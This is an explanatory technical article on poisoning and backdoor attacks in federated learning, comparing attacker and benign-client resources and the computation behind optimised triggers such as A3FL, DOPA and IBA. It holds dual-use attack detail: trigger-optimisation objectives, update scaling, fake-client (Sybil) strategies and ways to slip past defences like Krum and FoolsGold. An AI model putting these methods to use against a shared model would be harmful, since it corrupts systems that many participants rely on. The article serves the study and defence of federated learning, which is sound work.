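# Resource asymmetry between attackers and benign clients in federated learning

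## How federated learning works and how clients can poison it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many participants hold and do not share. The participants, called clients, may be phones, sensors, hospitals or laboratories. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the changed copy to a central server, which merges the copies into a new shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) for data on phones, much of which is private, too large to collect, or both.

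The data never reach the server, so it cannot directly check how a client produced its update. An attacker who controls a client can submit anything in the right format. Clients' hardware also varies widely, and an attacker may own or rent better hardware than any of them. Benign clients are those that follow the training procedure on their own data. Whether the attacker can use that hardware to outweigh them depends first on how the server combines the updates.

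### One training round

At the start of each round, the server sends the current model to a random subset of the clients. McMahan and colleagues use only a fraction of the clients each time, because adding more brought diminishing returns in their experiments. Each chosen client splits its examples into small batches and takes one gradient step per batch. A gradient step is a small change to the model's parameters that lowers the error on that batch. A client that has 500 examples, uses batches of 50 and makes five passes over its data takes 50 steps. A faster machine finishes sooner but takes the same number of steps.

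The client then sends the server its update, which is either the new parameters or their difference from the old ones. In the standard synchronous version, the server waits for the chosen clients, often only until a deadline, then averages their updates and starts the next round.

There are two common ways to average. McMahan and colleagues weight each client by the number of examples it holds. If client *k* returns parameters $w_k$ and holds $n_k$ examples, and $n$ is the total over the $K$ clients in the round, then

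$$w_{\text{new}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_k .$$

With equal weights, every client counts the same however much data it has:

$$w_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k .$$

Weighting by data size makes statistical sense because a model trained on more examples has a smaller expected error. *Robust Quantity-Aware Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2022) compared aggregation rules that account for data size with rules that ignore it, using three datasets with unequal client sizes and no attacker. The rules that ignored size performed consistently worse.

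Each client reports its own $n_k$. *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2021) points out that privacy leaves the server no effective way to check this number, and builds a "weight attack" that exploits this. Suppose ten clients hold 500 examples each, so that each has a weight of one tenth. If one of them reports 4,500, the total becomes 9,000 and that client's weight becomes one half. Misreporting the number takes no computation. *Federated Learning* (2021), an overview from a signal-processing perspective, treats this as a challenge specific to federated learning, in which a dishonest client corrupts both its own contribution and the way the server processes it. Portnoy and Hendler (2020) proposed truncating the reported sizes. *Probabilistic Inference for Learning from Untrusted Sources* (2021) explains that this bounds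 the influence of a client that lies.

Equal weights remove the problem. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for attacks and defences, uses them for this reason. It also notes that some attack papers use the weighted average and others the unweighted one. An attacker with 10% of the clients in a round therefore does not always have 10% of the weight in the average, and anyone comparing published results has to check which rule each paper used.

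### How far client hardware differs

Cross-device learning uses large numbers of small devices, such as phones or sensors, that each hold little data and come and go during training. Cross-silo learning uses a few organisations with large datasets and powerful computers, which stay for the whole of training. In *On the Security & Privacy in Federated Learning*, Abad, Picek and colleagues (2022) put a typical cross-silo network at 2 to 100 clients and say that cross-device networks can reach ten billion, with only around 5% of the devices available at a time.

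*Device-Induced Mobility Heterogeneity and Its Impact on Federated Next-Location Prediction* (Zanella, Delgado de Santos and colleagues, 2026) shows how much phones vary in processing power. It covers 53,253 phones on one operator's network in a European capital in the summer of 2024, and sorts their 178 models into three tiers by age, price and score on Geekbench 6, a processor benchmark. The centre of the top tier scores 5,619, about four times the 1,376 at the centre of the bottom tier. In the capital, 48.5% of the phones were in the top tier and 22.1% in the bottom. In a separate countrywide catalogue from 2022, the shares were 16.2% and 40.6%, so a sample from a rich city overstates how powerful phones are across the country.

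Training times can differ between devices even more than benchmark scores do. Mohammadi, Symeonidis and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Analysis of Asynchronous Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Devices*, trained a small speech model on five single-board computers, from a Raspberry Pi 3 with 1 GB of memory to a Raspberry Pi 4 with 8 GB. The two strongest boards took 65 to 75 seconds a round, and the two weakest took six to nine times longer. Processor speed explains only part of this gap, since over 60 rounds the weakest board used just 2.3 times as much processor time as the strongest (about 2,580 seconds compared with 1,120). The weak boards were also short of memory, and they sometimes dropped out and had to rejoin.

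Too little memory can also exclude a client altogether. *Emulating Heterogeneous Client Execution in Federated Learning* (Geimer, Fiz and Stripelis, 2026) reports timings for consumer graphics cards on an image model with 86 million parameters. One batch of eight images took 68.0 milliseconds on a recent RTX 4070 SUPER and 225.6 milliseconds on an older GTX 1080. A GTX 1050 with 2 GB of memory could not run the batch.

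*Beyond Assumptions* (2025), a measurement study on a real 5G network, found that even with identical hardware, five nodes took different times to train, mainly because they held different amounts of data.

Large institutions also differ widely in computing speed. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Cross-Facility Federated Learning for Scientific Foundation Models on Multiple Supercomputers*, measured four US supercomputers on the same language-model training task, using 64 nodes of each. Aurora processed over 2,100 examples a second, more than eight times Polaris's rate of about 250. Memory was again the main cause. Perlmutter, which has two kinds of node, processed about 1,200 examples a second with 80 GB chips and about 250 with 40 GB chips, because the smaller memory forced the software to split up the model and spend its time on communication. Mixed hardware is also used outside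 experiments. *From Pilots to Production* (2026) describes federated training across three US nuclear-security laboratories, two with NVIDIA H100 chips and one with AMD's MI300A. The training later ran on classified machines with the laboratories' own data.

These gaps are all between benign participants. An attacker who runs a phone's share of the work on a rented data-centre chip would presumably create a wider gap.

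### What poisoning is

Poisoning means manipulating a client's contributions to damage or steer the shared model. A malicious client is one whose submitted updates the attacker controls. It may be a genuine participant that the attacker has taken over or a fake client that the attacker has registered. Much of the literature instead uses "Byzantine", a term from distributed computing that also covers clients that are faulty but not malicious.

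In data poisoning, the attacker changes the training examples and then trains normally. Abad and colleagues give the example of relabelling handwritten 1s as 7s. They consider such attacks not very effective in federated learning, because averaging with benign updates dilutes them. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the training procedure or the update itself, for instance by reversing the update's sign or multiplying it by a large number.

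A malicious client doesn't always need much computation to do damage. Data poisoning takes about as much computation as benign training, but some model poisoning takes far less. In one variant that Shi and colleagues list, the client submits random numbers, which a cheap phone can generate much faster than it can train a model.

Those attacks can be untargeted, meaning that the attacker only wants to make the model worse. In a backdoor attack, the attacker wants the model to give a chosen output whenever an input carries a trigger, such as a small pattern of pixels in the corner of a photograph, and to work normally otherwise so that nobody notices. In their tests on small photographs, Dao and colleagues use triggers of five by five pixels, and the attacker poisons 20 of the 64 examples in each training batch. The attacker can fix the pattern in advance or compute it against the current model.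 The second method, called trigger optimisation, takes extra work.

Researchers usually measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of test inputs carrying the trigger, excluding those already in the attacker's target class, that the model assigns to that class. If 1,000 test images carry the trigger, 100 of them already belong to the target class, and the model assigns 810 of the other 900 to it, the attack success rate is 90%. This rate doesn't measure how the model handles clean inputs, so researchers also report ordinary accuracy.

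### Ten updates, one of them malicious

For example, in a round with ten equally weighted updates, nine benign clients might propose to change one model parameter by 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2, which add up to 9. If the attacker proposes *m*, the server changes the parameter by (9 + *m*)/10.

The attacker's update *m* has a weight of one tenth in this average. The weight doesn't depend on how much computation went into the update, so it is the same whether *m* took a second on an old phone or a day on a rented cluster, as long as it arrived before the deadline.

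The attacker's weight of one tenth does not limit the damage, however. If the attacker sends −19, the average is −1 and the model moves backwards. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a single malicious client can make any weighted average equal any value *U*. With ten equal weights, the attacker sends 10*U* minus the sum of the other nine updates. The attacker needs to know or guess that sum, but the computation is one subtraction.

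Servers therefore use robust aggregation, which combines updates in a way that limits the effect of outliers. The simplest such rule is the coordinate-wise median. For each parameter, the server sorts the proposed values and takes the middle one, or the mean of the middle two. In the example, both middle values are 1.0 even with −19 included, so the median is 1.0 and the attack fails. Blanchard and colleagues note that the median always lies between values that benign clients proposed, as long as those clients are in the majority. With six malicious updates out of ten, both middle values would come from the attacker.

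Krum, proposed by Blanchard and colleagues, compares whole updates instead of single parameters. Let *n* be the number of updates and *f* the number of malicious ones that the server is meant to withstand. For each update, the server finds the *n* − *f* − 2 other updates nearest to it and adds up the squared distances to get a score. The server uses the update with the lowest score as the result and discards the rest. In the example, *n* = 10 and *f* = 1, so each score is based on the seven nearest neighbours. An update of 1.0 scores 0.08, while −19 scores about 2,788.

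The proof for Krum requires 2*f* + 2 < *n*, which allows at most three malicious updates out of ten. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) adapts the rule to tolerate any *f* below *n*/2, which it describes as the optimal threshold, but the guarantee weakens well before *f* reaches that limit. For a similar adaptation, *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) gives an error bound proportional to how much the benign updates differ from one another. The bound is multiplied by 6(1 + *f*/(*n* − 2*f*)), which for ten updates is 6.75 with one malicious update and 18 with four.

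Both rules need a benign majority because the server receives ten unlabeled lists of numbers and can only treat the bulk of them as normal and the outliers as suspect. If the attacker supplies most of the updates, the benign ones become the outliers. The majority is counted over the updates submitted in that round, regardless of the clients' hardware.

Aggregation rules such as the median and Krum can fail even when most clients are benign. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example for the median in which three benign clients propose −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two malicious clients propose −4 and −2. The median is −0.1, which comes from a benign client but has the opposite sign to the benign average. The paper also shows that malicious clients can defeat Krum, under certain conditions, by all sending the benign average multiplied by a small negative number. These updates are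 identical to one another and close to the benign ones, so they can score well.

Krum needs a value for *f*, the number of malicious clients, but *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) observes that the server usually does not know this number. In *ByzFL*, a software library for testing robust rules, González, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025) warn that such rules can mistake benign updates for outliers and discard them when clients hold very different data.

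Against a robust rule, the crude −19 is useless, so the attacker needs an update that looks benign but still does harm. The library of González and colleagues includes attacks that try a range of strengths against the current benign updates and keep whichever pushes the server's result furthest from the benign average. This search takes more computation than sending a fixed strength, and the attacker still has only one update in ten, though a better-chosen one. It remains to be seen how much the extra computation can improve the update, and whether in some settings it also gives the attacker more weight.

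## Which resources an attacker can have more or less of

Resource asymmetry is a difference in computation, memory, bandwidth or time between attackers and benign clients. Attackers can have more of a resource or less of it. For example, an attacker who controls only cheap sensors may have less computing power than the benign clients. An attack also uses things that hardware doesn't directly supply, such as client identities and a share of the server's average. The attacker budget is everything that an attack consumes.

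### Ten separate resources

| Resource | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Computation per round | Arithmetic operations that the attacker performs to produce its updates for one round |
| Elapsed time | Seconds between a client receiving the model and its update reaching the server |
| Memory | The most working memory that the attack needs at any one moment |
| Bandwidth | Bytes per second that a client can receive and send |
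| Clients controlled | Identities whose updates the attacker chooses |
| Updates accepted | Malicious updates that the server actually uses |
| Aggregation weight | The share of the average that those updates receive |
| Data | Training examples that the attacker holds, genuine or artificial |
| Knowledge of other updates | What the attacker knows about benign updates when it computes its own |
| Coordination channel | A way for malicious clients to exchange information |

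An attacker with faster hardware can do more computation than a benign client in the same time. In *Beyond Corner Patches*, Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) built a backdoor that makes a model classify people in sunglasses as black-haired. Their malicious clients do more work than benign ones because they train on pairs of clean and edited photographs and optimise several goals at once. On the fastest of three graphics processors, labelled G4, one pass over the data took a malicious client 1.57 seconds and a benign client 0.58. The benign pass took 1.59 seconds on the slower A100, so a malicious client with a G4 can do more than twice the work of a benign client with an A100 in about the same time. Herath and colleagues conclude that a server can't reliably detect the attack by timing its clients when their hardware differs.

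Memory works more like a threshold. If a batch doesn't fit in memory, the attacker has to make it smaller, split the model or use another machine.

The number of clients an attacker controls also differs from the number of updates it gets into the model, because the server has to select a client before that client can submit an update, and may then reject the update. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) recorded both numbers in *SoK*, a survey and test of backdoor attacks that several clients carry out together. In one setting, the server accepted about 5% of the malicious updates when it used Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that keeps several updates, and about 64% when it used FLTrust, which compares each update with one that the server computes on its own clean data.

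Attackers' knowledge and ability to coordinate can also vary independently. In the benchmark by Dao and colleagues, the malicious clients share updates and triggers with one another but know nothing about the other clients or the server's aggregation rule. The attackers in *Power to the Clients* (2025) can barely communicate and have no information about benign clients' data or updates. In some attacks, the malicious clients only need to agree in advance, for example on which client plants which part of a trigger. In others, they exchange information in every round, which, as Lian and colleagues point out, requires the attacker to have a side channel and clients that take part at the same time.

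### An attacker budget without computation

Lian and colleagues define the attacker budget as

$$\mathcal{B} = (|\mathcal{M}|,\; U,\; P,\; \Omega,\; Q).$$

- $|\mathcal{M}|$ is the number of clients that the attacker controls.
- $U$ is the number of malicious updates that those clients submit.
- $P$ is the number of poisoned samples behind those updates.
- $\Omega$ is the updates' aggregation weight, added up over all rounds.
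- $Q$ is the total number of trigger pixels in the poisoned samples.

In the main tests, the server draws ten of 100 clients each round and weights them equally, and the attack lasts 200 rounds. With four malicious clients, $|\mathcal{M}|$ is 4. Each is drawn about 20 times, so $U$ is about 80. Each update has a weight of one tenth, so $\Omega$ is about 8 out of a total of 200, or 4%. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the trigger is four bars of six pixels each, or 24 pixels. If each malicious update uses 40 poisoned photographs, $P$ is about 3,200 and $Q$ is about 3,200 × 24 = 76,800.

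If each malicious client plants only one of the four bars, $Q$ falls to 19,200 and the other terms stay the same. Lian and colleagues call two attacks "update-matched" if they agree in $U$, $P$ and $\Omega$, and "pixel-matched" if they agree in $U$ and $Q$. Splitting a trigger over the same samples can't satisfy both conditions. They needed this distinction to find out whether split triggers work better or whether earlier studies had only given split triggers more attackers. The extra attackers turned out to be the main explanation.

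$U$, $P$ and $\Omega$ measure the updates that clients submit, including any the server rejects. If the server rejects half of the 80 updates, $U$ is still 80 and $\Omega$ is still 8, so Lian and colleagues record acceptance separately.

The budget has no term for computation. This omission matters even in the paper's own preparatory runs, which varied how many passes malicious clients made over their data. On CIFAR-10, two, four and six passes gave attack success rates of 72.7%, 81.5% and 83.8%. These figures come from a single random seed, so they indicate the size of the effect only roughly. Benign clients made two passes, so an attacker making six did about three times as much training per update. The extra training does not change the number of clients, the number of updates or the weight. It might change $P$, but the definition leaves open whether a sample that a client uses in six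 passes counts once or six times.

The budget does not count the computation used to optimise a trigger. *DOPA* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) takes 61 seconds per round on a desktop graphics card to compute a five-by-five-pixel trigger, but a fixed pattern of the same size in the same number of samples would have the same $P$ and $Q$.

A computation term would have to cover work done before training as well as work done for each update. One way to write it is

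$$C = C_0 + \sum_{u=1}^{U} c_u ,$$

where $c_u$ is the work behind update $u$, including any attempts that the attacker discards, and $C_0$ is work that belongs to no particular update. The two parts need separate figures because a round deadline can constrain $c_u$ but not $C_0$. Herath and colleagues, for instance, use an image-editing model to add sunglasses to 300 photographs per malicious client and remove the bad results by hand. An attacker could do all of that weeks before the first round.

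The term should count operations, because seconds depend on the machine. When Herath and colleagues trained a second model, VGG-16, on the same photographs, a malicious pass of the same attack took 1.6 times as long as a benign one on the G4, 2.1 times on the A100 and 1.3 times on a third processor, the L4. Dividing $c_u$ by the number of operations needed for a benign update would also show how much more work the attacker does than an ordinary participant. Memory and bandwidth would need their own terms, since a count of operations doesn't show whether the model fits on the device or how long it takes to send.

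### Richer, equal, poorer or mixed

Let *a* be the computation that an attacker can complete for one malicious client in a round, and *b* the computation that a typical benign client can complete in the same time. There are four possible relations:

- **Richer:** *a* is greater than *b*.
- **Equal:** *a* and *b* are about the same.
- **Poorer:** *a* is less than *b*.
- **Unequal among the attacker's own clients:** *a* differs from one malicious client to another, so no single comparison describes them all.

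Herath and colleagues' timings illustrate the first three relations for the same attack. If the attacker has a G4 and the benign clients have A100s, both finish a pass in about 1.6 seconds. If everyone has an A100, the attacker needs 3.30 seconds and a benign client 1.59. If the attacker has an L4 and the benign clients have G4s, the attacker needs 4.44 seconds, more than seven times the 0.58 seconds a benign client needs.

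An attacker with one server and fifty hijacked sensors is an example of the fourth relation. Its average computation per client may seem adequate even though the server provides nearly all of the total. Whether the sensors benefit from the server depends on the coordination channel. If they can receive a finished update through it, their own processors hardly matter.

The same comparisons apply to memory, bandwidth and time, and the result can differ by resource. For example, an attacker may have far more computing power than a benign client but a slower connection. The result also depends on which benign client the attacker is compared with, since an attacker with a mid-range phone has more resources than some participants and fewer than others.

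### Converting one resource into another

A resource is convertible if the attacker can use it to get more of another. For example, computation can partly replace knowledge. In the attack by Qin and colleagues, the attacker controls one client out of 100 and can't see any other client's update. The server draws ten clients per round for 50 rounds, so the attacker expects to take part only five times. It copies the shared model three times and trains each copy on a different part of its own data, at a different learning rate. It then searches for a trigger that works on all three. The copies stand in for the benign clients, but they are only guesses, because the attacker trains them on one client's data.

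Qin and colleagues also found a case in which an attacker could substitute computation for accepted updates. In some runs on CIFAR-10, Krum rejected every malicious update, yet the trigger still worked on 40–50% of test images. They then tried an optimised trigger on a model that had never received a malicious update, and it succeeded 50.38% of the time. The trigger apparently exploited a weakness that ordinary training had produced. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, the attack's success rate against Krum was below 1%, so an attacker couldn't rely on this substitution.

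When the server weights every update equally, an attacker can use computation to gain aggregation weight only by creating more identities or getting more updates accepted.

### Four hard cases

An attacker who hijacks a phone and forwards its work to a rented GPU has plenty of computation and memory, and the phone supplies genuine data. The attacker still has only one client, which the server selects no more often than any other. Renting a larger GPU can produce a better-crafted update or shorten the calculation. It can also let the attacker gain knowledge through simulation, as in the attack of Qin and colleagues. Bandwidth may become scarce, because the phone has to send the model to the GPU and receive the result as well as communicate with the server. These transfers take up some of the time the GPU saves, and the deadline determines whether using the GPU is worthwhile.

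**Fake clients on one machine.** An attacker who runs every fake client on one machine can create many identities and coordinate them with almost no effort. *MPAF* (2022) argues that this costs much less than taking over genuine phones, whose anti-malware software the attacker would have to defeat. Free Android emulators can run many simulated phones on one computer, and *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) describes an attacker who does this on a laptop. These arguments concern the cost of running fake clients. If a service admits only devices it has verified, the attacker would face a further obstacle that computing power may not overcome.

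Where registration is open, an attacker can use computation to run many fake clients and so gain more weight in the aggregation. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) observes that when all clients have equal influence, enough fake ones can overpower any number of honest ones. If 1,000 fake phones joined 9,000 genuine ones, they would have 10% of the expected weight.

The attacker's server may still have little computation for each fake client. Suppose it is 100 times as fast as a phone, and 200 of its fake clients are selected in the same round. If it trains a separate update for each, every fake client gets half a phone's computation. The attacker could save work by sending the same update from all 200, but FoolsGold, the defence proposed in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, reduces the influence of clients whose contributions are too similar.

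Attackers are also short of genuine data and knowledge. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) describes a fake-client attack in which the attacker sees only the shared models that the server sends out, and builds its updates with the help of a randomly initialised model. Computation can partly make up for missing data. In *Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), a malicious client creates fake clients and artificial data, which avoids the overhead of sharing real data among them.

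Suppose five similar hospitals train a model together with equal weights, and an insider at one of them attacks using only that hospital's machines. The insider has 20% of the weight, takes part in every round, and has a large set of genuine patient records, but has little access to extra clients or computation. The hospitals' hardware is about equal, so an attack that doubles the work also roughly doubles the time, unless the insider trains less or prepares in advance. Running the machines overnight provides more computation, but only for work that doesn't depend on the latest model.

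The insider can also learn something about the other hospitals' models with very little computation. If the server uses a plain average, the insider can multiply the new shared model by five and subtract its own contribution to get the sum of the other four. The insider gets this sum one round late and can't tell from it what each hospital contributed. With only two hospitals, the same method would reveal the other one's model exactly.

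An attacker that hijacks 200 weak sensors in a federation of 1,000 equally weighted clients has 20% of the expected weight, along with whatever genuine data those sensors hold. Each sensor has little memory, computation or bandwidth, so the attacker's hardware is equal to the benign clients' if they are the same kind of sensor, and poorer if they are mostly phones. Totals across the botnet can be misleading, since the sensors can only use their combined memory for one large model by splitting the model and exchanging results over slow connections.

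The attacker can use its weight in place of computation by sending crude updates, such as random numbers, although robust aggregation may remove them. It can also divide the computation among compromised clients. In *Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation* (2025), each compromised client trains its own triggers and a coordinator combines them. This requires a coordination channel, and every client has to finish its part within a short interval during training, which a sensor may be unable to do. If the attacker adds one powerful server, the server can compute the update and the sensors only have to forward it. The sensors then need enough bandwidth to receive and send a full update, and the server has to vary the copies if a defence such as FoolsGold checks for similar updates.

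## What optimised backdoor attacks compute and what the extra work gains

An attacker whose update counts for one tenth of the average can still choose what that update contains. In a backdoor attack, extra computation on this choice usually goes into optimising the trigger, so that the model learns it more easily or already partly responds to it. Some published attacks add no computation to normal training, while others multiply a client's work many times. In some tests the extra work turns a failed attack into a perfect one, and in others it makes no difference.

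### How to count the extra work

For each batch, a training step consists of a forward pass, which computes the model's outputs, and a backward pass, which computes how the error would change with each parameter. A client with 500 examples and a batch size of 64 has eight batches, seven full and one of 52, so two epochs (two passes over all its data) take 16 steps.

Researchers use similar numbers. Dao and colleagues give each client at most 500 examples and use batches of 64. *A3FL* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023), which introduces the attack of that name, divides 50,000 photographs among 100 clients and has each client train for two epochs.

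Optimising a trigger also takes forward and backward passes, but the attacker keeps the model's parameters fixed and updates the trigger's pixels. If the attacker in the example takes 100 trigger steps before training, its total rises from 16 steps to 116, or 7.25 times the benign client's work.

That figure is a little too high, because a trigger step can take less compute than a training step. By a common rule of thumb, a backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, and half of the backward pass goes on parameter gradients, which updating the trigger doesn't require. If a forward pass takes one unit, normal training takes 48 units, and 100 trigger steps that skip the parameter gradients add 200, so the ratio is about 5.2. The counts below ignore this saving, since not every implementation makes it.

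The ratio also depends on how much data the client has. A hospital with 5,000 examples would take 158 steps for two epochs, and the same 100 trigger steps would multiply its work by only 1.6. Compute-heavy trigger optimisation is therefore most noticeable on clients with little data, such as phones.

### Attacks that add no passes

With a fixed trigger, the attacker stamps a chosen pattern on some training examples, changes their labels to the target class and trains as usual. The objective is

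$$\min_w \; \sum_{\text{clean}} \mathcal{L}\big(f_w(x),\, y\big) + \sum_{\text{poisoned}} \mathcal{L}\big(f_w(x \oplus \delta),\, \tilde y\big),$$

where $f_w$ is the model with parameters $w$, $\mathcal{L}$ measures its error, $y$ is the true label, $\tilde y$ is the attacker's target class and $x \oplus \delta$ is the image $x$ with the trigger $\delta$ on it. The poisoned examples take the place of clean ones in the same batches, so the client still makes 16 steps.

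An attacker can then scale the update by multiplying it by a constant:

$$\Delta' = \gamma\, \Delta .$$

$\Delta$ is the difference between the client's trained model and the shared model. In a round with ten equally weighted clients, multiplying the attacker's $\Delta$ by $\gamma = 10$ cancels the division by ten in the average. If the benign updates are small, as they tend to be late in training, the new shared model is close to the attacker's. Scaling takes one multiplication per parameter and no extra training passes.

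A fixed trigger and scaled updates may be enough against plain averaging. Dao and colleagues tested this attack on CIFAR-10 with malicious clients that took part in only one round, and it succeeded 99.4% of the time. However, scaling is easy to counter. The success rate fell to 0.8% when the server used the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging, and to zero with norm clipping, which shrinks any update above a size limit. Krum, which favours updates that are close to their nearest neighbours, was much less effective, and the attack still succeeded 75.8% of the time. Dao and colleagues explain that the scaled updates were far from the benign ones but close to one another, so Krum scored them well.

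Trigger optimisation is therefore most useful to an attacker who has to keep its updates to an ordinary size.

### Triggers computed by gradient steps

The simplest optimised trigger is the one that makes the current shared model, with parameters $\theta$, most likely to choose the target class:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_\delta \; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x \oplus \delta),\, \tilde y)\big].$$

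The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the attacker's own data. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass.

F3BA, an earlier attack by Fang and Chen, uses a different objective. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the attacker looks for a trigger that changes the model's internal representation of an image as much as possible. If $\phi(x)$ is that representation, the objective can take the form

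$$\delta^* = \arg\max_\delta \; \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \phi(x \oplus \delta) - \phi(x) \big\rVert^2 .$$

This again takes about one forward and one backward pass per step, plus a forward pass for each clean batch, whose result the attacker can store and reuse. The attacker also flips the signs of some of the model's parameters, which takes little compute, and optimises the trigger and the local model together.

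Under both objectives, the attacker tunes the trigger to a model on its own machine, but the trigger has to work on the shared model after the server has merged in the other clients' updates. Zhang and colleagues measured success on both models when five of 100 clients were malicious and the server used plain averaging. F3BA reached 100% success on the attacker's local model as soon as the attack began, but less than 20% on the shared model in the first few rounds.

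A3FL tries to close the gap by preparing for a hostile future. The attacker copies the shared model and trains the copy to give triggered images their correct labels, as a defender who knew the trigger might do. It then looks for a trigger that works on both the current model $\theta$ and this resistant copy $\theta'$:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_\delta \; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x \oplus \delta),\, \tilde y) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}(f_{\theta'}(x \oplus \delta),\, \tilde y)\big].$$

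The number $\lambda$ sets the copy's weight in the search. Zhang and colleagues lower it automatically as the copy drifts from the current model, because a copy that has fully unlearned the trigger would make the search too hard.

Every trigger step now runs through two models, so it takes two forward and two backward passes. After a set number of trigger steps on one batch, the attacker makes one training step on the copy. With $J$ batches and $T$ trigger steps per batch, the extra work is

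$$J\,(2T + 1)$$

pairs of forward and backward passes. If the attacker makes 100 trigger steps in total, one per batch, the extra work is 300 pairs. The client's total rises to 316, or 19.75 times the benign 16. The attacker repeats the calculation whenever the server selects one of its clients, because the shared model has changed in the meantime. The cost therefore belongs to each update and not to preparation before training.

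DOPA, the single-client attack of Qin and colleagues, replaces the resistant copy with its imitations of benign clients. The objective averages the error over these $R$ copies:

$$\min_\delta \; \frac{1}{R} \sum_{r=1}^{R} \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(f_r(x \oplus \delta),\, \tilde y)\big].$$

At every step, the attacker computes one gradient per copy and combines them, giving more weight to the copies that the trigger already fools. It also measures how closely the gradients' directions agree and takes a larger step when they are similar, on the reasoning that a change that helps on all the copies should also help on the real shared model.

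With three copies and 100 trigger steps, DOPA takes 300 pairs of passes, the same as A3FL in the example, and also has to train the copies. If each copy trains for one epoch on a third of the 500 examples, that adds nine steps and brings the client's total to 325, about 20 times the benign work.

### Trained trigger generators

An attacker can also train a second neural network that produces a different trigger for every image. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *IBA*, propose an attack of this kind. The generator takes an image and returns a small change to it, spread over the whole picture instead of a patch in the corner. In simplified form, the objective is

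$$\min_\psi \; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x + G_\psi(x)),\, \tilde y\big)\big], \qquad \lVert G_\psi(x) \rVert \le \varepsilon,$$

where $G_\psi$ is the generator, $\psi$ stands for its parameters and $\varepsilon$ limits how visible the change may be.

Each step takes a forward and a backward pass through both networks. If a step through the generator takes $g$ times as much compute as a step through the model, 100 steps add $100(1 + g)$ units. With $g = 0.5$, that is 150 units, which brings the attacker's total to 166 units, or 10.4 times a benign client's work. The attacker also runs the generator forward on every image it poisons.

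The actual number of training steps in IBA has no fixed limit. According to Dao and colleagues, malicious clients keep training the generator until the attack's success on the local model passes a threshold. The amount of work can therefore vary between rounds and clients, and Dao and colleagues criticise the design because a slow client could delay the whole round.

Targeting more classes adds work. An attacker who wants a separate optimised patch for each of ten classes has to repeat the trigger steps ten times. Venomancer, another generator-based attack, lets the attacker choose the target class when using the trigger, so one generator can cover all ten, but the attacker has to train it on many target classes instead of one.

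### The same client under each attack

The table compares the attacks on the same client, which has 500 examples and trains for two epochs in batches of 64. It assumes 100 trigger or generator steps for every optimised attack, so it compares the computation per step but not the number of steps an attacker would need.

| Attack | Extra pairs of passes | Total | Multiple of benign work |
|---|---|---|---|
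| Fixed trigger | 0 | 16 | 1 |
| Scaled update | 0 | 16 | 1 |
| F3BA | about 100 | about 116 | about 7.25 |
| IBA, with a generator half as expensive as the model | equivalent to 150 | 166 | 10.4 |
| A3FL, with one trigger step per batch | 300 | 316 | 19.75 |
| DOPA, with three copies | 309 | 325 | 20.3 |

Zhang and colleagues report that malicious clients in A3FL optimise the trigger for 40 epochs, but they don't say how these divide into batches and steps per batch. If "40 epochs" means 40 trigger steps, one per batch, the extra work is 120 pairs of passes and the client does 8.5 times the benign work. If it means 40 passes over all eight batches, there are 320 trigger steps. The extra work is then 648 pairs (41.5 times the benign work in total) if the attacker takes 40 steps on each batch in turn, or 960 pairs (61 times) if it updates the resistant copy after every step.

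Measured running times give a rough check on how much computation the attacks need relative to each other. Qin and colleagues report that DOPA optimises its trigger 2.9 times faster than A3FL on CIFAR-10 and 5.1 times faster on Tiny-ImageNet. If the batches are the same size, DOPA's advantage can't come from less computation per step, since it computes three gradients per step and A3FL computes two, or about three if training the copy is included. To be 2.9 times faster, DOPA would have to take only about a quarter to a third as many steps as A3FL. It might need fewer steps because it takes larger ones when the gradients agree. However, the comparison comes from DOPA's developers, and running times also depend on how well each program is written.

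Malicious clients can share the extra computation. In A3FL, one randomly chosen malicious client optimises the trigger in each round and the others reuse it. Suppose the server selects five malicious clients and the trigger takes 120 extra pairs of passes. The five clients' ordinary training takes 80 pairs, so the total is 200, or 2.5 times the benign work. If each client optimised its own trigger, the total would be 8.5 times the benign work. But sharing requires the other four clients to wait for the trigger and to have a channel for receiving it. It also reduces the work only when the server selects several malicious clients in the same round. With ten malicious clients out of 100 and ten clients selected per round, the server selects only one malicious client on average.

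### Errors in the published code

Zhang and colleagues report that A3FL, with one malicious client out of 100 and norm clipping on the server, succeeded on 99.75% of triggered CIFAR-10 images. The best of four other attacks, including F3BA, reached 13.9%. Under CRFL, a defence that clips updates, adds noise and takes a majority vote among several noisy models, F3BA needed ten malicious clients to do about as well as A3FL. On these figures, extra computation could replace a large number of malicious clients.

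Dao and colleagues report an error in A3FL's official code that casts doubt on the size of this advantage. The code lets pixel values in poisoned images range from −2 to 2, but they say inputs must lie between 0 and 1, so the trigger could use brightness levels that no real image can have. When they corrected the range, the attack became significantly less effective, though they don't say by how much. Their correction assumes that the software scales pixels to between 0 and 1. If it instead subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which is also common, values outside that range are legitimate.

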